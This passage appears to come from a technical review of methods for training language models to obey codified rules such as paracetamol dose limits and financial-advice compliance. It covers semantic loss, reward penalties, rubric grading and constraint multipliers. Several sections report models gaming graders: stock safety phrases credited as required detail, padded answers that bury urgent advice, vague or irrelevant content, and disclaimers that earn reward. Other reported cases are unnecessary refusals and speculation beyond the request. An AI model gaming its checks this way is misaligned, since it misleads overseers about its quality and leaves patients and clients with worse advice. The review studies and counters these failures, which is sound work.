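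The permitted probability is 0.90 + 0.03 = 0.93, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.93, or about 0.073. *Constraint-Aware Training* (Kim, 2026) gives the formula used in the last column. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "4 hours" falls and the other two rise in proportion to their current probabilities.

The gradient on a forbidden continuation equals its probability, so when training lowers the probability from 0.07 to 0.001, the gradient also falls to 0.001. The penalty therefore affects common violations most and rare ones very little, even though the rare ones may be the ones that matter when a violation could cause an overdose.

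Semantic loss also counts an answer one milligram over the limit the same as one ten times over, whereas the hinge penalty grows with the size of the violation. A developer could multiply each answer's probability by its hinge penalty and add up the results, which keeps the gradient and accounts for severity. In this example, the total is 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035. Neither version penalizes a dose too small to help, or no dose at all, so only the task loss discourages answers that follow the rule but are useless.

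### What the penalty adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers already contains this penalty. Kim shows this by splitting the usual loss for one token into two parts. If $y$ is the token in the reference answer and $p(S)$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens, then

$$-\ln p(y) = -\ln p(S)\; -\ln\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}$$

The first part is the semantic loss for that token, and the second measures how well the model chooses among the permitted tokens. If the reference answer says "6 hours", the ordinary loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.1054, which splits into 0.0726 for the rule and 0.0328 for the choice between six and eight hours. Adding a semantic loss with weight $\lambda$ raises the weight of the first part from 1 to $1 + \lambda$, but gives the model no information that the reference answer did not already supply.

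The penalty can help more when reference answers are missing, scarce or wrong. A developer may have thousands of patients' questions but compliant answers to only a few of them. The task loss requires a reference answer, but the semantic loss requires only the question and the rule, so the model can also train on the unanswered questions. Xu and colleagues tested this with pictures of clothing and the rule that each picture belongs to exactly one category. When only 100 pictures were labelled, adding semantic loss raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every picture was labelled, it made almost no difference (89.9% without it and 89.8% with it).

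*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rules that language models had translated into logic. When the translation was correct, adding semantic loss changed the average F1 score by between 0.00 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were concentrated on heavily constrained tasks such as Sudoku, where they reached 0.11 to 0.15. The paper explains that the network was probably already learning from the ordinary loss to avoid invalid combinations.

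Kim draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same equation. If a program will block forbidden tokens when the model is used, training can drop the first part and leave the model's capacity free for the second. In a synthetic language where 12 of 61 variable names were allowed at a time, small models trained this way predicted the right name better than conventionally trained models at every size tested, even when Kim applied the same filter to the conventional models. The method requires a program that can judge each token as the model writes it, which is plausible for a dose limit but not for a rule like "fair and balanced".

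### Longer answers

The example above had three continuations, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token answers. Computing the exact semantic loss requires the total probability of all the answers that comply.

The sum is hard to compute partly because of the number of forms, and partly because a language model's probability for each token depends on every token before it. The networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments gave each output a probability that did not depend on the other outputs. A program could therefore compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum, which is often fast even when the number of solutions is enormous. With a language model, a program can't reuse parts of the sum this way, because even the chance that the fortieth token is "four" depends on all the possible ways of writing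 the first thirty-nine.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023), in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*, replaced the exact sum with an approximation around one sampled answer. The model first writes an answer $y$. At each position $i$, the program tries every token in the vocabulary while keeping the rest of the answer fixed, and it works out how probable each substitute is given all the other tokens. It then treats the positions as independent:

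$$\tilde{p}_y(\tilde{y}) = \prod_i p(\tilde{y}_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is an altered answer and $y_{-i}$ is the sampled answer without its $i$-th token. Since the positions are now independent, the circuit method works again. The program adds up $\tilde{p}_y$ over the altered answers that satisfy the rule and takes the negative logarithm of the sum.

Suppose the sampled answer is "take 1,000 mg every 6 hours". With the rest of the answer fixed, suppose the strength is 1,000 mg with probability 0.8 and 500 mg with probability 0.2, and the interval has the same probabilities as before. Only 1,000 mg every four hours breaks the limit, since 500 mg every four hours is 3,000 mg a day. The approximate probability of a violation is 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056, and the pseudo-semantic loss is −ln 0.944, or about 0.058.

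The approximation assumes that the interval does not depend on the strength. It also stays close to the sampled wording, so it barely accounts for an answer that gives the same advice in another form, such as "two tablets with each meal and two at bedtime". Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured a spread of 35.1 bits for the approximation, compared with 80.9 bits for the model's own distribution. The method also requires a lot of computation, because scoring every substitute at every position of a 100-token answer means evaluating about five million altered answers.

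Someone still has to write the rule as a formula over tokens. *An Analysis under a Unified Formulation of Learning Algorithms with Output Constraints* (Song and Lee, 2024) compared several ways of turning rules into losses, and one of its test rules required the output to contain exactly three times as many b's as the input. A logical formula for even part of this rule had to list every possible set of three positions, which took too much computation to be usable, although a program to count the b's in a finished output is easy to write. Rules about total daily dose are similar, because a formula would have to list every combination of tablet strength, number of tablets and dosing interval, in every wording.

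### The early experiments

Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections removed. Adding semantic loss raised the share of its outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%. On a second task, ranking types of sushi by a person's preferences, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%.

These large improvements came from the exact loss with a complete and correct rule, yet 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings broke the rule. Many of the paths that followed the rule were also wrong, since only 28.5% of the outputs were the shortest path. Similarly, a dose can be under the legal limit and still be wrong for the patient.

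Ahmed and colleagues saw smaller gains where they could measure the rule directly. Their loss raised the share of correct Sudoku solutions from 22.4% to 28.2% and the share of valid paths across computer-game maps from 76.6% to 79.0%.

They also applied the pseudo-semantic loss to ordinary text, with a rule banning a list of slurs and swear words. GPT-2 continued each of a large set of prompts 25 times, and a separate classifier checked the continuations for toxicity. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation for 34.1% of prompts. Fine-tuning on the model's own harmless text cut that to 14.1%, and adding the pseudo-semantic loss cut it to 9.8%.

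A plain word ban sets the probability of every listed word to zero, so the model cannot break the rule as written. The original GPT-2 with the ban still produced toxic text for 27.9% of prompts, because it could be abusive in other words. By contrast, training on harmless text and penalising the listed words also changed behaviour the list did not cover. This broader effect could be more useful than strict enforcement for a standard such as "fair and balanced", which any written rule can only roughly approximate. For a maximum dose, the written rule is the actual requirement, so guaranteed compliance is more important.

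### Larger models and factual rules

Much of the later work on language models uses yes-or-no questions instead of long answers, so computing the loss requires only the probability of one word. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model on rules such as "if something is a flower, it is mortal". They measured how often the model accepted the second half of a rule when it accepted the first.

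On things that were not in this training data, consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.99. A system that left the model unchanged and corrected its answers with an external solver reached 0.91. Ordinary fine-tuning did badly with only a few facts, but with 75% of the available facts, it and training with the penalty both reached 0.98. As in the earlier experiments, the penalty helped most when data was scarce. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, a fuller version of the work, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report that the loss can combine several rules and that its effect carries over to unseen facts of a similar kind.

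With if-then rules, the model can also reduce its penalty without becoming more accurate. Take the rule "if a cold remedy contains paracetamol, it counts towards the daily limit". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the first half and 0.6 to the second. It then breaks the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, for a loss of about 0.45. Training can lower this loss by raising the 0.6, as the developer wants, or by lowering the 0.9, which would teach the model that the remedy contains no paracetamol. Calanzone and colleagues prevent the second outcome by adding known facts to the rule. If the remedy does contain paracetamol, the only permitted outcome is "yes" to both halves, so denying the ingredient increases the loss.

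Deshmukh and Gupta (2026), in *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model to say whether one thing causes another in a described network of causes. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model collapsed to answering "yes" to everything and was right 27.7% of the time. With semantic loss it reached 70.4%, hardly better than the 70.1% it scored before any fine-tuning. In their formulas, the semantic loss and the ordinary loss are both the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Putting up to 30% more weight on the same quantity seems unlikely to prevent the collapse, so some other difference between the training runs may be responsible.

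### Medical and financial advice

The direct evidence in these two fields is very thin. Medicine has a longer record with systems that output a list of drugs instead of text. *DNMDR*, one such system, predicts a probability $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ for each drug from a patient's records, and *DNMDR* (2025) gives the penalty for known interactions as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ddi}} = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\, \hat{y}^{(i)} \hat{y}^{(j)}$$

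where $A_{ij}$ marks the pairs of drugs that interact badly. This works directly, because the probabilities are the output. But the system must eventually turn them into a prescription, usually by keeping every drug above a threshold. If training lowers two interacting drugs from 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.6, their product falls from 0.72 to 0.42, yet with a threshold of 0.5 the patient still gets both. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) describes this gap and uses the interactions in the final drug lists to adjust the penalty weight during training.

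The same thing can happen in text. If a model gives "4 hours" a probability of 0.60 and training lowers it to 0.52, the semantic loss drops from 0.92 to 0.73, but a product that always picks the most likely token will still recommend the same overdose. A falling penalty is therefore weak evidence of fewer violations, so the developer has to generate answers and check them.

For medical text, the nearest experiment is in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (Abdullah, Cambria and Živković, 2026), which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented clinical cases. The model wrote eight answers to each case, and a separate network scored them for safety using a large database of drugs, diseases and interactions. Training favoured the higher-scoring answers over the lower-scoring ones. The loss also included a term tied to the database, with a weight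 of 0.05.

Without the penalty term, the share of safe answers on 500 test cases fell from 90.8% to 85.4%. The penalty seems to help, but the paper never defines it, so readers can't tell what it penalised. Removing the scoring network caused a much larger drop, to 74.6%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from ranking sampled answers. The same network supplied the training scores and decided which test answers were safe. A separate rule-based checker passed 86.4% of the full model's answers, which gives some support for the overall method but doesn't show whether the penalty helped.

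Other medical projects build the rules into the training data or the reward instead of adding a penalty term to the loss. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns clinical guidelines into executable functions and uses them to produce training questions with correct answers. By Kim's equation, learning from those answers already penalises answers that contradict them, so the developer does not need a separate term. *Fine-grained List-wise Alignment for Generative Medication Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a drug list one drug at a time and uses a reward to handle drug interactions.

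There is even less evidence for finance. *Fin-Ally* (2025) fine-tunes a financial-advice model on expert-approved answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, aiming to make its advice neutral and polite. Dou and colleagues trained a violation detector rather than a model that gives advice. Neither project measures what happens when a model that gives financial advice is penalized for breaking a contribution limit or projecting a return. The case for such a penalty in finance rests on the mathematics and on results with grids, puzzles and small language models.

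### What the model has learned

The penalty is used only during training. The finished model contains no readable rule stating the 4,000 limit, so an auditor can only find out which limit it applies by asking it questions and checking the answers.

The model may also have learned something narrower than the rule. If most of the training questions were about 500 mg tablets, "two tablets every six hours" would nearly always have complied, and a model could bring its loss close to zero by making that phrase more likely. With 650 mg tablets, the same advice adds up to 5,200 mg a day. The loss doesn't distinguish a model that adds up the dose from one that has learned the phrase, unless the training questions include cases where the two would give different answers.

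The penalty's effect on new cases depends on how closely they resemble the training cases. Calanzone and colleagues' model did well on unfamiliar things similar to those in its training. Abdullah and colleagues found that unfamiliar drug combinations remained a notable source of errors. Gaps in the rules also carry over to the model. When Abdullah's team deleted a tenth of the connections in their database, starting with the most severe interactions, the share of safe answers fell from 90.8% to 86.1%, nearly as low as after deleting a fifth at random.

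They also describe how a model can satisfy a scorer without becoming safer. It may replace a drug's name with the name of its class, add a condition that technically meets the rule without changing the recommendation, or refer the patient to a doctor more often. A model trained against a dose checker could likewise learn to give vague advice with no figures.

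## Rewarding compliance through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gets around the missing gradient because it needs only the checker's verdict on each finished answer. The usual reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$R(x, y) = H(x, y) - \lambda\, C(x, y)$$

Here $H$ is a score for helpfulness, $C$ is 1 if the checker finds a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is again the penalty weight.

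### One round of training

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers to a question about back pain. One recommends 1,000 mg of paracetamol every four hours, which exceeds the daily limit, and scores 0.9 for helpfulness because it appears to offer the most relief. The other three keep to the limit and score 0.6. Without a penalty, the group averages 0.675, so the overdose answer is 0.225 above average and training makes it more likely. With a penalty of 0.5 for exceeding the limit, that answer's reward falls to 0.4 and the average to 0.55. The answer is now 0.15 below average, so training makes it less likely.

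The aim is to raise the average reward over everything the model might write, and the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,R(x, y) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,R(x, y)\,\nabla \ln P(y \mid x)$$

The checker affects the update only through the reward $R$, a number that multiplies the gradient of the model's log probability. This log probability is differentiable with respect to the parameters, so training doesn't require differentiating the rule. The checker can therefore be a short program or a human compliance officer.

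However, the program estimates this sum from sampled answers, so the penalty has no effect when none of the answers in a group breaks the rule. If the model recommends an overdose 7% of the time, about 44% of groups of eight answers will contain one. If it does so once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups will. Like semantic loss, the penalty weakens as violations become rare.

### How large the penalty must be

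A rule-breaking answer that earns 0.9 beats a compliant one that earns 0.6 unless the penalty exceeds 0.3. If the checker catches only half of violations, the average penalty is half the weight, so the weight must exceed 0.6. False alarms raise the threshold further, because they penalise compliant answers too. With $m$ for the share of violations missed and $a$ for the share of compliant answers flagged, as before, the condition is

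$$\lambda > \frac{H_{\text{violating}} - H_{\text{compliant}}}{1 - m - a}$$

For a checker that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant answers, the weight must exceed 0.3/0.85, or about 0.35.

The weight λ also has an upper limit. Suppose "ask your pharmacist" earns 0.2 for helpfulness and the checker never flags it. A useful compliant answer earns 0.6 − 0.05λ on average, so once λ passes 8, the model earns more by refusing to help. A developer can search between these limits by hand or let the training program adjust the weight.

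This arithmetic assumes that the checker misses violations at random. If it always misses one wording, such as "take two more whenever the last dose wears off", that wording receives the full 0.9 at any weight. A larger penalty only discourages the wordings the checker can catch.

The penalty's size can also matter less than expected, because many versions of GRPO divide each answer's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In the group of four above, the overdose answer then scores −1.73 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 10. A bigger penalty mostly shrinks the differences between the compliant answers' scores, so the model learns less about which of them is best.

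### Rule-based rewards and financial advice

An early example is the rule-based reward model that OpenAI described in 2024. It penalised policy violations while GPT-4 was also learning from human feedback, according to *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026). Liu (2026) applied the idea to finance in *ToolRLA*, training an assistant that looks up portfolios and fund data for investment advisers. Answers could earn up to 3 points for format, correctness and efficiency, and lost 10 for a compliance violation. Text patterns caught promised yields, recommendations of individual stocks and invented data, and a small classifier checked for subtler problems such as implied forecasts.

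A perfect answer that broke a rule therefore scored −7, below any compliant answer. A penalty of 5 was too small, even though it would have given that answer a score of −2. Missed violations could explain this: if the checker caught fewer than 60% of them, a perfect rule-breaking answer would average more than zero and could score higher than a poor compliant one. Raising the penalty to 20 brought no further gain.

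The headline fall in the violation rate, from 12% to 0.8%, is measured against an older system with a different design. On the same 500 test queries, a model trained with a pass-or-fail reward broke the rules 6.5% of the time. A version that had the separate compliance penalty, but added the parts of the correctness score instead of multiplying them, still broke them 6.2% of the time. Liu reports that removing the penalty increased violations, but gives no figure. Liu credits most of the final improvement to a later stage, in which compliance officers compared pairs of answers and the model learned to favour the ones they preferred.

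One answer shows why the officers were needed. An adviser asked whether a client had made any large withdrawals. The model reported a $500,000 withdrawal, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and that the adviser should monitor her emotional state. The answer passed the checker because it promised no yield and recommended no stock, but it broke the firm's standards by speculating about the client. The officers' preferences taught the model to report only the withdrawal. They also made it refuse 8% of requests unnecessarily at first. About 300 extra examples and a stronger constraint to stay close to the earlier model cut this to 1.5%. The evidence comes from one researcher's internal data, so other groups can't repeat the test.

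A developer can set the whole reward to zero instead of subtracting a penalty. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) reports using this method at the software company Intuit for advice that a judge model classified as seriously harmful to a business. The developer can't strengthen this deterrent by increasing a penalty, so it works only if the judge catches enough harmful answers. If a harmful answer would otherwise earn 0.9 and the best safe one earns 0.6, the judge must catch more than a third of the harmful answers for the safe one to earn more on average. If the best safe answer earns only 0.1, the judge must catch more than eight in nine.

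The trained model's quality score rose from 8.46 to 9.51 out of 10, as expected, since it had trained against the same judge. Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore added a check that did not use the judge. They matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions and estimated from past records how gross profit had changed at similar companies that took it. The share of recommendations linked to a negative effect fell from 19.4% to 15.5%. The untrained model came last of six on the judge's scores but second on this measure, so the judge's ranking was a poor guide to business results. The test for harm also relied on judgement rather than a written regulation.

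### Training a model to recall the rules

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to recall written policies and reason about them before it answers. The developer first gives a model the policy text and collects its reasoning and answers, then trains on those examples with the policy text removed so that the model learns to recall the relevant rule itself. The developer can then use reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with the policy in its prompt scores the answers. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, deliberative alignment avoids the need for long prompts, which slow the model down and may lead it to overlook the relevant instruction.

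For the ISA question, such a model might write that the allowance is £20,000, that the saver has already paid in £15,000 and that £5,000 remains. Reasoning like this suits rules with exceptions better than a memorised phrase does, but the model still needs retraining when the law changes. The training examples for one system, Context Reasoner, came from regulatory standards, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

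Reasoning about rules helps when the rules are in the prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested a method that has a model work through written specifications in three steps, with no further training. The method scored 62.9% on following the specifications without being needlessly unhelpful, about six points higher than ordinary reasoning and up from 51.0% with no reasoning. This result doesn't show how reliably a model recalls a rule that is missing from the prompt, which is the harder part of deliberative alignment.

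### Grading lists in medicine

A good medical answer has to do more than avoid violations, so researchers often reward it using a rubric, a list of what the answer should contain or avoid. A judge model marks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. The best-known set of rubrics is HealthBench. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025).

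Writing a new list of criteria for every question is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (2026) replaced these lists with general criteria that apply to many questions, and models trained on them performed about as well as models trained on lists that people wrote for each question. This is encouraging for codified rules, because a dose limit or a required warning also applies to many questions.

### The psychiatric-intake study

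*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed medical experiment with safety penalties. A team led by Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, to conduct a first psychiatric interview, suggest diagnoses and propose a plan.

A second model played the patients, using 48,243 invented psychiatric cases, and the training mix also included general medical cases. The simulated patients had changing moods and could withhold or play down symptoms. They revealed some facts only after the trainee had built trust or asked the right question. After each interview, a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the whole conversation. The reward was

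$$R = 3R_{\text{clinical}} - F_{\text{critical}} - F_{\text{red-team}} - E$$

The clinical score $R_{\text{clinical}}$ ran from 0 to 1 and covered diagnosis, management, communication and record-keeping. $E$ penalised technical errors and very long interviews. $F_{\text{critical}}$ was the largest applicable penalty from one group, including 3.0 for recommending a treatment unsafe for the patient and 2.0 for inventing facts. $F_{\text{red-team}}$ was the largest from another group, with 2.0 for missing a warning sign of acute harm and 1.5 for under-triage (failing to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent care).

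An unsafe treatment could thus cancel a perfect clinical score, while under-triage could cancel at most half of one. Only the largest penalty in each group counted, so a model that had already missed a warning sign received no further penalty for failing to escalate, although its clinical score could still fall.

Before and after training, Schmidgall and colleagues tested the model on 256 new cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Some patients hid a crisis behind a minor complaint, and others pressed for a prescription they should not have. The researchers used no outside safety filters.

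| Violation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe treatment (contraindication) | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Under-triage | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| Missed warning sign (red flag) | 10.9% | 6.2% |

Unsafe treatments fell from 16 cases to two, by far the largest proportional drop of the three. They are the closest to a codified rule, since drug labels often list them, but they also carried the largest penalty, so the study can't show which of these explains the drop. After training, the model still failed to escalate 33 of the 256 cases, about one in eight.

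Grades from human experts supported the general improvement. In 60 pairs of consultations, psychiatrists played the patients and a separate panel of psychiatrists graded the transcripts. The trained model scored higher than the original in 76.7% of pairs. The panel found an inappropriate treatment in 11.7% of the trained model's consultations and 20.0% of the original's, but in such a small sample the difference could be due to chance.

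Schmidgall and colleagues call safeguards outside the model "a precondition rather than a recommendation" because the remaining errors were omissions. A filter can block an unsafe prescription, but it has nothing to block when the model fails to ask about suicidal thoughts. They recommend checklists that prevent an interview from ending too early, monitors that look for unexplored warning signs, and review by a clinician. They also say the system is not ready to work on its own.

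### Satisfying the grader without informing the patient

The psychiatric study used models from the same family, Gemini, both to grade during training and to measure the results. On a separate set of ordinary intake cases, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna did the grading. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning what the Gemini grader scored highly.

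A model can easily earn credit from a grader with stock safety language. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the grader marked the item as done.

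To find out how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that a grader had credited during training and deleted the content that the criterion required, leaving only the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the answers it had credited before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. Training with such graders does little to encourage a model to include the required details. A stock sentence can be enough for AB 3030, but if a rule requires a warning about a particular drug interaction, a patient learns nothing useful from "all medicines carry risks."

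A warning can also make bad advice look safe. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that models answering questions related to eating disorders sometimes first recommended a specialist and then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe. A checker that only looks for a referral would reward such answers, though the study did not trace the pattern to training rewards.

When a grading list is long, a model can make up for missing the most important item by meeting many easy ones. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), reinforcement learning on medical grading lists raised a small model's coverage of the criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for getting the main decision right for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria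 for that case. In an emergency case, its first instruction to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited answers from the untrained model and found that naming one more specific item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Any developer can easily run this test, for example by removing the maximum dose from good answers and checking whether the reward drops.

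To fix this, they grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the answer met the whole group. A further condition cancelled the credit if the answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, while coverage rose to 35.0. A model did all the scoring, including on the physicians' criteria.

A better grader also helps, up to a point. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger judges check the grading-list items for which a medical model had just begun to earn credit. With a weak grader, the share of this credit that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical grading mistakes were giving full credit for half of a requirement, assuming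 something the answer never stated, and accepting an answer on roughly the right topic. Even with the stronger grader, judges who did not see the grading list preferred the model's answers from before training. Its answers after training were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the lists had mostly rewarded completeness.

These studies compare one imperfect judge with another. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by using computer access rules, for which a program could work out the exact reasons behind every decision. They trained a model to explain each decision and deliberately rewarded it using a faulty checker that did not penalize irrelevant reasons. The checker's score reached 0.940, but the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one case the model cited eight facts when only three mattered.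 With an exact checker, true quality rose to 0.871 on average. A checker that tested only whether the final decision was right taught the model almost nothing, because nearly every answer passed and 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

When the team repeated the experiment with other models and settings, the damage was in the same direction but varied in size. The result is also a warning for deliberative alignment, because a model may learn to cite every rule if the grader rewards it for citing the relevant one and doesn't penalise it for citing irrelevant ones.

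### Penalties that change during training

Developers can respond by adding a penalty whenever they notice a new trick. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) did this when diagnostic models began adding rare diseases to every case and giving diagnoses vague enough to match almost anything. It detected vagueness by checking whether a diagnosis also matched a list of similar but wrong ones.

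Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the process. They trained a counselling model with a reward model, $r_{\text{RM}}$, that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent replies, looked for bad habits that seemed to earn high scores, and could add one to a list of penalties. A judge then checked every new reply against the list:

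$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$. The system dropped a penalty once no reply in a step triggered it.

The team measured quality on MindEval, a test in which a judge model rates a model's conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. With the reward model alone, the score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, even as the reward kept rising. With evolving penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also improved the scores given by two other judge models.

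The system found 20 habits over 200 steps, including putting a self-protective disclaimer before an observation and asking several questions at once. Without penalties, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay". Retraining the reward model on the faults did not solve the problem, because the counselling model then exploited mostly different ones. This supports revising penalties during training and suggests that no fixed list will be complete.

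The method suits habits that appear in many replies. As Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, it can't prevent a fault before it appears. It also keeps a new penalty only if the fault turns up under at least two of the 16 prompts it samples. If a model recommended an overdose once in every thousand answers, independently of the question, the chance of finding two such answers in at least one of the roughly 40 inspections would be about 2%. A known dose limit therefore needs a penalty from the start, and the developer should keep that penalty even when violations seem to have stopped.

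## Setting a limit on violations instead of a fixed penalty

A compliance officer might accept a missing disclaimer in one answer out of a hundred, but nobody can predict which penalty weight will produce that rate. The right weight depends on the checker's errors, how much helpfulness a violation adds and how easily the model finds a compliant alternative. With a fixed penalty, the developer has to pick a weight, train the model, measure the violation rate and start again with another weight. Liu compared different penalties for the financial assistant in this way. The developer can instead set the acceptable rate and let the training program find the weight.

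### A weight that adjusts itself

Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable violation rate. With $H$ for helpfulness and $C$ for the checker's verdict, as before, the problem becomes

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[H(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all questions and answers. Because $C$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its average is the violation rate. This average constraint limits the overall rate but sets no limit for any single case.

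The usual way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[H] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C] - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier. As long as it stays the same, the model trains on the same penalised reward as before, since $\lambda\varepsilon$ is only a constant. But after each batch of answers, the program also adjusts the multiplier:

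$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{v} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the measured violation rate in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the limit is 1% and the step size is 10. If 5% of the answers in a batch break the rule, the weight rises by 0.4. If 0.5% do, it falls by 0.05.

The limit can turn into a target. When the violation rate drops below 1%, the penalty weakens, and if violations still raise the helpfulness score, the rate drifts back up. That may be fine for a missing disclaimer, but a developer would prefer a limit of zero for recommending an overdose. With a limit of zero, the updates never lower the penalty weight, because a measured rate can't be negative. Occasional false alarms then keep raising the weight until the model gets more reward for refusing to help. Small batches also make the updates noisy, since one violation among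 64 answers is a rate of 1.6%.

### The argument for limits

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat any non-negotiable requirement as a limit instead of adding a fixed penalty for violating it. They tested both approaches on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights, spanning six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. To enforce the limit, they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. With the other five, the multiplier grew too slowly. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it.

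Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found one that worked. But they argue that many step sizes lead to the same limit, whereas each weight leads to a different result. In another of their examples, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. Adjusting the multiplier lengthened a single run by about 5% in the classifier test and by less than 2% in a test with sparse networks.

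Sometimes no fixed weight works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ no higher than 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any weight $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any weight above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the limit holds but $\cos x$ is as large as it can be. Raising the penalty weight could similarly take a language model from too many violations to needless caution, with no useful weight in between. The basic multiplier update oscillates on this problem, but it reaches the right answer once a correction damps the oscillation.

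Setting a limit can also improve accountability. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% is a visible decision that a compliance officer can question, whereas lowering a penalty weight from 10 to 8 looks like routine tuning, even if it lets more violations through.

Ramirez and colleagues also consider objections to limits. A penalty suits a soft preference, such as shorter answers, better than a limit does, because no particular length is unacceptable. Fixed weights are simpler to use, and a little tuning often gives an adequate result. Limits can be hard to enforce in large networks, where the multiplier may oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues reply that an adequate trade-off isn't enough when a requirement must be met, and that training with fixed weights is equally difficult. Their reply is convincing for a maximum dose but less so for "fair and balanced", where the developer would have to invent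 the threshold.

The last objection is that a model can meet a limit on its training data and still exceed it on new cases. This is harder to answer, and Ramirez and colleagues can only reply that fixed penalties have the same weakness. They recommend building the requirement into the model instead where possible. For example, if a model outputs a dose as a number, its final layer could cap that number at the maximum allowed dose.

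### From Safe RLHF to current methods

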